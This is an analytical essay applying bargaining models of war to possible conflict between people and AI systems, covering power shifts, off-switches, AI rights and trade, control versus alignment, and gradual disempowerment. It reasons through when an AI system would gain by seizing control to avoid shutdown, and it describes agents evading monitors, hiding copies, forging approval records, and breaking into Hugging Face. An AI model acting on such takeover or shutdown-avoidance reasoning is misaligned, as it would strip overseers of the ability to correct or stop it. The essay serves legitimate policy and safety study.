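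### Why a growing power may be unable to buy peace

A war can also start when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose people and an AI system have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year would take both. The AI system's chance of winning is 40% now and will be 95% next year. If people fight now, they can expect 60% of 200 units, less 10 for the cost of fighting, which is 110.

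If people keep the peace, they can get at most 100 units this year. Next year a war would be worth 5 − 10 = −5 to them, so they would accept nothing rather than fight, and an AI system that could dictate the terms would give them nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to them, and they fight.

Both sides would do better than they can expect to do in a war now if people received 60 units each year. People would have 120 units instead of 110, and the AI system would have 80 instead of 70. The AI system would agree to this, but next year it would have no reason to hand over 60 units to a party it could easily defeat, and nobody could make it do so. Even if the AI system gave up everything this year, that would not be enough to prevent war.

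The result depends on how far power shifts and on who sets the terms afterwards. If the AI system's chance rose only to 70%, people could insist on at least 20 units next year, and a large enough share this year would keep them from fighting. In this example, they fight only if the chance will rise above 80%. They would also not fight if they could hold the AI system to 85 units next year, the least it would accept, because the remaining 15 would bring their total to as much as 115.

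Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power quickly. Their performance improves fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems may also help to improve AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. He thinks sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since rational parties can often adjust to gradual change by revising their bargain. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a sudden change of this kind.

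Some things people and AI systems might bargain over would change the balance of power. States face this problem when they bargain over high ground, because whoever holds it is better placed to win the next war. Goldstein's examples for AI are an off-switch and a right to self-improvement. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and people who allow an AI system a little self-improvement give it slightly more power. Either concession makes it easier for the other side to demand more later.

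### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, concerns how a war is fought. A focal point is an obvious place to stop that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often rely on such lines to limit a war without a formal agreement.

In Goldstein's game, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without a limit that both recognise, neither side may be that confident.

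Many of the usual limits on war depend on the two sides being vulnerable in similar ways. Each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own, but any AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians to spare. AI systems may also have no cities or territory, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities. A rule against biological weapons would protect people but not AI systems.

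These are better reasons to expect that a war would become total than that one would start. If both sides foresee a more destructive war, they have more to gain by avoiding it. With costs of 30 each instead of 10, the range of acceptable AI shares in the first example widens from 30–50 to 10–70. Schelling was most interested in limits that enemies reach without talking, but people and AI systems could also discuss limits openly, though they would still need a reason to believe each other.

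### Goldstein's remedies and how they conflict

Goldstein recommends addressing information failures with better tests of the abilities that matter in war, research into how AI systems reach decisions, war games, and systems that reason in ways people can follow. To address power shifts, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and prevent AI systems from improving one another. He suggests creating focal points by separating military from civilian AI systems, giving AI systems bodies, or publishing a price list, an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that matches each human city with a computing cluster. He also proposes a territory for AI systems, perhaps Antarctica, so that any war would be about its borders.

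Some of these measures work against one another. Better tests help when the two sides disagree about their odds of winning, but in the two-year example people fight because they know how strong the AI system will become. Governments that improved their tests without capping growth might therefore make an attack on AI systems more likely. A territory would give both sides something to lose, but it would also give the AI systems a base from which to grow stronger. Goldstein wants AI systems to have many different designs to make it harder for them to act together, but this would also make it harder for them to keep a common promise.

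He also hopes to benefit from the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never fight one another, by admitting AI systems to existing democracies or creating a democratic AI state. The evidence for this finding comes from democracies with human voters, who bear many of the burdens of war and cannot copy themselves before an election, so it is hard to know whether any of it would apply to AI systems. The model most strongly supports capping the growth of AI capabilities, because a cap directly removes the power shift, but rival states would have to agree to it.

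### What people could threaten or promise

Deterrence requires people to threaten something that the AI system values and to leave it alone if the system complies. Developers retire even well-behaved models when better ones arrive, so a system that wants to keep running may expect to lose everything whether or not it complies. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that legal penalties would therefore add little deterrence. A system whose goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it knows that the company will replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%.

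*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov 2026) models the same problem from the AI system's side. The system earns one unit of reward in each period, values next period's reward at 99% of this period's, and faces a 1% risk in each period that people will permanently shut it down. Staying under human control is worth about 50 units to it. If it takes control, it loses C units once and is safe from shutdown afterward, which is worth 99 − C. Taking control is therefore better for the system whenever C is below 48.75. A system that cares less about the future has less reason to take control. If it values next period's reward at 90% of this period's, the threshold is only 3.74, even with a 10% risk of shutdown in each period.

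The shutdown risk in this model doesn't depend on how the system behaves, so raising it makes matters worse. For the patient system, a risk of 5% a period raises the threshold from about 49 to 82 units, while a risk of 0.1% lowers it to 8. A threat of shutdown can deter the system only if behaving well makes shutdown less likely.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown and the cost were 10 units, the patient system would need about a 61% chance of success to try a takeover. Few AI systems could be that confident in the near future, and the people guarding them can lower their chances of success.

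Saklakov then argues that if the system would lose nothing by taking control, no stable peace exists, because people who realise this will shut it down first. If it would lose by taking control, peace is possible, though either side might still attack out of fear. But this argument compares takeover only with the present arrangement. It ignores the possibility that people could offer the system something better, which is the omission Fearon criticised in older theories of war. In the example with a cost of 10 units, the patient system would prefer takeover at a 1% risk of shutdown but not at 0.1%. People could therefore keep the peace by promising to shut it down less often, if it had reason to believe them.

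People might not keep a promise to an AI system. A company can go bankrupt, and a government can overrule the company or change its own policy. An AI system with no legal standing could not enforce the promise in court. People might store the system's weights, set aside computing power for it or give it a share of what it earns, and these measures would be more convincing if an independent body held the weights, computing power or money. But they would not reassure an AI system that valued none of these things.

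Threats have the same weakness. People could deter a system that wanted to finish a bridge by threatening to demolish the bridge, but only if they knew about it. Otherwise they would have to threaten the data centres, whose machines hospitals and banks also use.

AI systems might be better than people at making credible promises. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers AI systems that let rivals inspect copies of them, or that jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. These ideas are meant for conflicts between AI systems. At best, they would let an AI system make credible promises to people but not the reverse, since people cannot offer copies of their minds for inspection. Researchers also cannot yet read an AI system's goals reliably enough to check its promises. Clifton warns that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they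 can make such commitments.

Firm commitments can cause wars too. Suppose that, in the first example, the AI system binds itself to accept no less than 45 units before it learns that people have bound themselves to offer no more than 35. Both sides would prefer either division to war, but they end up fighting.

### Trade and legal rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein think that, under present law, people and capable AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A misaligned system's owner has reason to switch it off or reprogram it, the system has reason to resist, and each does best by striking first. They think a right not to be switched off would not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew stronger. Such a right would also benefit one side only at the other's expense.

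"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, as companies can. An AI system might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. People and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, since after a breach no victim would be left to sue. But courts could enforce many small exchanges, and both sides would lose the gains from future trade if they fought.

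The table uses invented payoffs to show how this might work. In the second column, each side also gains 3 units a year from trade for ten years, as long as neither attacks.

| | No trade | Ten years of trade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 30 each | 60 each |
| One attacks | 50 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 50 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Both attack | 10 each | 10 each |

In this game, each side does better to attack if there is no trade, whatever the other side does. Trade does not guarantee peace, but it makes keeping the peace the better choice for a side that is more than 50% sure the other will do the same. Twenty years of trade would lower that threshold to 20%.

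Salib and Goldstein point out that states that trade with each other seem less likely to go to war. The record is mixed, since Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Trade with AI systems also carries a more specific risk, because an AI system that earns money can buy computers, which may increase its chance of winning a later war. If that chance rose far enough, the shift in power would lead people to attack early. Trade therefore works best as a way to prevent war if the gains from it grow faster than the advantage either side could get by attacking.

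It also works only while the AI system wants something people can provide. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last longer than many expect, because people may keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AI systems become better at all of it. An AI system whose time is extremely valuable might still pay people to do jobs it could do faster itself. But their argument excludes the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

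### Peace on terms that leave people worse off

Mohseni examines what happens as that need disappears. A bargain guarantees each party only as much as it would get if bargaining failed, which may be less than it had before the parties met. In the first example, an AI system with a 95% chance of winning a war would get between 85 and 100 units in any peaceful deal, so people could be left with almost nothing even without a war.

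In Mohseni's model, people have two sources of leverage over an AI system that does not care about them: it needs what they supply, and they can impose costs on it. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and the AI system could produce 70% as much without them. It could then give them up to 30% and still do at least as well as it would without them, so a deal that leaves both better off is possible. If it could produce 90% as much without them, it would give them at most 10% for what they supply, so such a deal would be possible only if they could also threaten it with losses of more than another 10% of its output.

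Such a deal would be possible but not certain. An AI system with enough bargaining power would pay people just enough to keep them working, even if it depended on them completely.

Once the system needs nothing from people and they cannot hurt it, their welfare depends on how much it cares about them. Mohseni measures care as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the system puts on human welfare instead of its own goal. With the same 20% share and the model's units, the system would need a weight of at least 0.76 if it could turn all the resources into 10 units of its goal, and at least 0.97 if it could turn them into 100. Mohseni stresses that the exact figures depend on how one measures the two kinds of benefit. The trend towards 1 also depends on the assumption that the system's appetite for resources has no limit, and a system that could be satisfied would need to care much less.

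Mohseni argues that law does not solve this problem. Property rights protect people who have lost their leverage only if somebody enforces them, and the enforcer would then be another AI system or a constraint built into the first one. Either way, people would again depend on an AI system's goals. This is a serious objection to relying on rights permanently, but it does not rule them out as a temporary measure. Mohseni recommends building the means to enforce later promises while people can still halt the development of more independent systems.

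The weakest part of the argument is the premise that human leverage will decline. Mohseni assumes this and gives reasons, such as robots that could take over chipmaking. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI system would still need them. An AI system might also leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without interfering with what they have. The cooperation would then end, but people would be no worse off than before.

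### Where the bargaining model stops applying

The model is most informative when the two sides have comparable power. If an AI system has a 5% chance of winning, a war is worth −5 to it, so people need not offer it anything. This was roughly the situation in July 2026, when OpenAI could end its agents' runs without negotiating. At the other extreme, an AI system that was certain to win at no cost would accept nothing less than all 100 units. If capabilities grow quickly, the period between these extremes, when bargaining matters, could be short, and people who saw it ending would have the strongest reason to fight.

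Fearon also treats each side as a single party and sets aside cases in which leaders benefit from a war while their citizens suffer the harm. An AI company might similarly take a risk that would mostly harm others. It is also uncertain whether copies of a model would act together. If 100 AI systems signed an agreement and each independently had a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 37%.

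Agreements can also change which systems survive. Mohseni considers AI systems that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 20% of their resources to people, while others leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the others and confiscate 30% of what they hold, they lose 15% on average, less than the well-behaved systems give up, so they spread. An agreement with the original population would gradually lose its signatories.

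People are also divided, and competing states may offer an AI system better terms than any joint agreement would. Only those who control something the system cannot get elsewhere have leverage. Mohseni finds that if the system can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until none gains from the deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips could remain well off after everyone else had lost their bargaining power.

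The calculations also assume that each side knows roughly what the other wants. Suppose people think the AI system would lose 10 units in a war, but it has hidden copies of itself and would lose nothing. It would then hold out for 40 units instead of 30, and an offer of 35 would lead to war. The AI system might also want people to have less. If it would lose 10 units in a war, but disliked each unit that people held half as much as it liked a unit of its own, it would refuse any share below about 37. If it cared only about reducing what people had, it would refuse any share below 50, the most that people would give.

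An AI system might equally want something that is easy to provide. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly seem to have wanted a passing mark, which OpenAI could have given them and lost only a useful test result. A government that assumed every AI system wanted as much power as possible might fight one that it could easily have satisfied.

Unlike a state facing a rival, people can first try to retrain an AI system and bargain only if that fails. Successful retraining may be as bad for the system as defeat, because nothing would then pursue its present goal. A promise to leave it running would therefore be worth little to it unless people also promised not to change its goal.

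## The case for continuing to treat AI as an instrument

A government that promised not to change an AI system's goals would be treating the system much as it treats a foreign state. Many researchers think this would be a mistake. Some argue that it would excuse the people who build and use AI, and others that people can keep AI systems under control. Still others think that competition between people explains enough of the danger, or that nobody can say clearly what a superintelligent opponent would be.

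These arguments might show that AI systems are not strategic actors, or only that calling them actors leads to bad decisions. In the second case, officials should choose their words carefully, but they still can't expect the systems to behave like tools.

### Who answers for what an AI system does

In world politics, people use duty and blame to guide and censure conduct. Erskine argues that no current AI system can bear either, so blaming a machine in effect blames nobody and lets the people and governments who used it escape responsibility. She counts even the Super aEgis II, an armed robotic sentry tested in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, as a tool. If it shot a farmer, investigators would have to ask who put it there and why.

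Erskine thinks this danger is more immediate than any future superintelligence, because existing tools already change how people deliberate and see their own responsibility. An officer who believes the machine chose the target may stop asking whether he should have approved it.

The argument is even stronger between states, where no court can reliably settle who was at fault. Suppose a state's AI system has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of damage abroad, and better controls would cut the chance to 5% at a cost of 8 units. A state that has to pay for the damage would buy the controls, because they save it 15 units on average. If other governments accept the excuse that the system acted on its own, the state saves nothing by buying them. States can also use the excuse to hide deliberate attacks. An attack that brings the attacker 10 units is not worth a penalty of 30, but it becomes worthwhile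 if victims believe the excuse more than two-thirds of the time.

Companies can also be tempted to explain an incident by what their models did and leave out their own decisions. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI described its agents' attack on Hugging Face as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". That is probably accurate, but a reader could miss that OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues.

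Some critics go further and think that warnings about AI as a threat in its own right help technology companies by drawing attention away from present harms such as biased software and the loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set this out as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found part of its causal reasoning weak. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the worry. They examined warnings about human extinction, so their findings apply only loosely to the narrower claim that AI systems can be parties to a conflict.

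One can accept Erskine's argument and still regard some AI systems as strategic actors. An employee is an actor, yet courts often make employers pay for what their employees do at work. Erskine also says that blame requires freedom from interference by other agents and from forces beyond one's control. A government might therefore try to avoid blame by saying its AI system had become an independent agent, but it could just as well call the attack a malfunction. The answer to both excuses is that the government chose to run the system with the controls it had.

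Erskine gives good reasons to deny that current AI systems are moral agents and to avoid language that implies they are. But her argument does not show that a rival could predict what such a system will do by studying its owner's wishes.

### Whether people can stay in charge

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" does not imply that its effects will be small.

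Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argued that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that a new ability must go through many steps before it is widely used. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. This can be very slow, and air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. Each step gives people a chance to limit what AI does. Many of the limits also lie outside the AI systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that people could control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

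The attack on Hugging Face gave some reason to doubt this view. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while security specialists mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accept parts of both accounts. They think known methods would have prevented the attack, and want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

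But they also write that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem". They think people will keep control of more capable agents only with enough investment in research, in turning known methods into usable tools, and in organisational changes that get companies to use those tools. They describe themselves as cautiously optimistic, a more guarded position than they took a year earlier.

The attack also raises a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the harm comes from deployment. OpenAI was only testing the agents, and most of them ran on a model it had not released. Customers, regulators and professional bodies had little chance to intervene because there was no product yet. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running about 1,200 agents on connected computers is already a kind of use, and that OpenAI could have done it more safely. That is fair, but one company, which may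 be in a hurry, would still have most of the control at that stage.

Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply switch off a superintelligence, because it would have a strong reason to stop them and might copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain leverage, or persuade somebody to leave it running. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, whose title seems to count against this prediction. But talking a guard into releasing a prisoner may be much harder than winning an argument.

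The two sides are partly discussing different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor look only as far ahead as they think anyone can usefully prepare for. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves repeatedly, though even then they expect bottlenecks outside the systems to prevent superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such self-improvement are arguably already visible in the work AI agents do for AI developers.

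Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and control holds, AI systems could still be strategic actors. Control without alignment means preventing a system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals, much as prison guards vary their patrol times because prisoners watch for patterns. Successful control would show that AI systems have little power outside the places where people guard them, so diplomats could ignore them even though the engineers who design the controls could not.

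People can also lose control of something that is not an actor. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times. That description does not mention goals, so it would also cover a faulty program that kept buying shares because nobody could access the computer it ran on.

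### Competition without an AI party

Competition might push people aside even if no AI system had that goal. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by whether one group was mainly accountable for the technology, what that group expected, and whether it meant to do harm. One of their six types covers harm from AI that no single group created. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

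Critch and Russell also tell a longer, fictional story. Companies adopt software to help managers, who find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that keep people in charge cannot match the prices of automated rivals, so almost all of them automate or fail. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster. In time, mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. For years, life gets better in almost every country. Then the companies begin to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but by then people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

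Critch has elsewhere called such patterns agent-agnostic processes, because the outcome hardly depends on which agents take part. In a related argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues wrote in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and may serve them less well as AI takes over these roles. This could happen without any AI system seizing power.

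In an invented example, ten companies can each gain 5 points by replacing their human managers with software, and each replacement does 10 points of harm, spread equally across all ten companies. A company that replaces its managers gains 5 points and bears 1 point of the harm it causes, so it goes ahead. Once all ten have done so, each has gained 5 points and lost 10. The argument does not require the software to have goals of its own, and a different board of directors would face the same choice.

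A tax of 4.5 points on each replacement would solve the problem, because a company would then lose half a point each time it replaced a manager. But suppose the software has acquired the goal of staying in charge and forges records of human approval, so that inspectors detect only half of the replacements. The average tax falls to 2.25 points, and replacing managers becomes profitable again. The regulator would have to double the tax or find evidence that the software could not forge. Competition explains why the companies automate in both cases, but the tax fails because of the software's forgeries.

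Critch and Russell do not claim that AI systems cannot have goals of their own. They consider the misalignment of individual systems a real problem and object only to treating it as the sole source of large-scale risk. Their classification does make such goals hard to see, because its categories concern the creators. An AI system that plotted against its makers could come under "worse than expected", along with a popular product that causes new problems for its users. Critch and Russell concede that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, such as one that sorts disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. The fact that every disaster fits their scheme therefore does not show that the creators' choices explain those disasters.

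The production web story also includes AI parties to some extent. Its companies pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human managers. In the worst endings, people perish or fight a war against the automated companies. People at war have to anticipate what their enemy will do, but it is hard to say when in the story the companies became an enemy. The story shows that people could reach a very dangerous position before any AI system acted against them, but it does not rule out that one would do so later.

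### A threat that is hard to define

Fearon, whose model of war Goldstein applied to AI, is sceptical for a different reason. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of it, and he regards "vastly exceeds human capabilities" as a placeholder. He argues that if analysts can credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, there are endless threats and no defences, and they can no longer compare policies sensibly. The only rational course would then be to destroy all such research immediately, by force if necessary. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go.

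Fearon gives some examples from nuclear strategy. If AI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. If AI could build a perfect missile defence, a rival could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the defended country the way criminals smuggle drugs. If AI could detect all the smuggling too, Fearon says only "That would really be something" and offers no countermeasure.

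He thinks it is more productive to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict which route an army will take if the general decides by a private coin toss. It could not calculate whether two countries will be at war in three years, because too many small events affect the outcome. It might design a brilliant weapon, but people would still have to build factories and make thousands of decisions before an army could use it.

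Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They add that many leading experts have signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. Given the stakes, they think it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if it is probably unfounded.

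This is a good reply to anyone who treats vagueness as evidence of safety, but Fearon does not quite do that. He mainly argues that AI is unlikely to let one state escape another's nuclear retaliation. He goes through Mitre's five national security problems and says he has no considered views on the one about artificial entities with their own agency. He worries more that AI will help terrorists and small groups, and he is right that a government cannot prepare for an opponent with unlimited powers. Rendall and colleagues would probably answer that the government should avoid creating such an opponent.

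An AI system also does not have to be superintelligent to be a strategic actor. The agent that invented false identities to press a software maintainer was far from superintelligent. Fearon's doubts therefore apply to some predictions of AI takeover, but much less to the claim that an AI system might mislead an inspector or take sides in a crisis. Some of his own advice would also suit an opponent that plans, since a general gains by hiding his route only if someone, human or artificial, is trying to guess it.

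### Using both descriptions

People often treat something as an actor while holding someone else responsible for it. A postman thinks about what a fierce dog is likely to do, but if it bites him, he sends the bill to its owner. Officials can likewise treat an AI system as an actor when predicting what it will do next and whether it will behave differently when it expects inspectors, and still treat it as an instrument when deciding who should pay for harm, who could have prevented it, and which rules would make companies and governments more careful.

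In the cyber race, where one state's AI system broke into a company in another state to get computing power, it is useful to describe the system as both an instrument and a strategic actor. The second government can demand compensation from the first, whatever the system was trying to do. The second government's engineers should also look for hidden copies and find out whether the system avoided places where it expected someone to notice. If they assumed it was only carrying out orders, they might stop searching once the first government had told it to stop.

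It is harder to describe an AI system as both an instrument and a strategic actor once nobody can direct or stop it. Its owner may still owe compensation, because that liability does not depend on control, but threatening the owner will no longer stop an attack.

A government that treated AI systems only as instruments would probably spend too little on tests for hidden goals, monitors designed for systems that try to evade them, and records that those systems cannot alter. It would also have no plan for a system that had escaped its owner's control.

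A government that treated AI systems only as strategic actors might neglect liability, security inside AI companies and the competitive pressure that leads states to deploy systems early. It might also offer concessions to a system that its developer could repair, or fail to notice people using obedient AI systems to seize power.

Some policies are worth having whether AI is treated as an instrument or as an actor. In the same Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage suggests that governments could check compliance with an AI agreement by accounting for how companies and countries use their computing power. The aim would be to reduce "dark compute", the computing power whose use nobody can explain. Brundage is concerned with companies and countries that cheat, but the same accounting would help investigators find an AI system that was running copies of itself without permission.

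Liability rules can also make it harder to find out whether AI systems have goals of their own. Suppose a company sees signs that its system is evading the monitors. Reporting this would cost the company 20 units in claims and lost business. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that regulators will find out and impose a penalty of 50, which costs it 15 on average, so it keeps quiet. It would report if regulators cut the cost of a prompt report to 10, or if the chance of discovery rose above 40%. Regulators who cannot inspect companies closely enough to raise the chance that far may have to accept less compensation in return for earlier warning.
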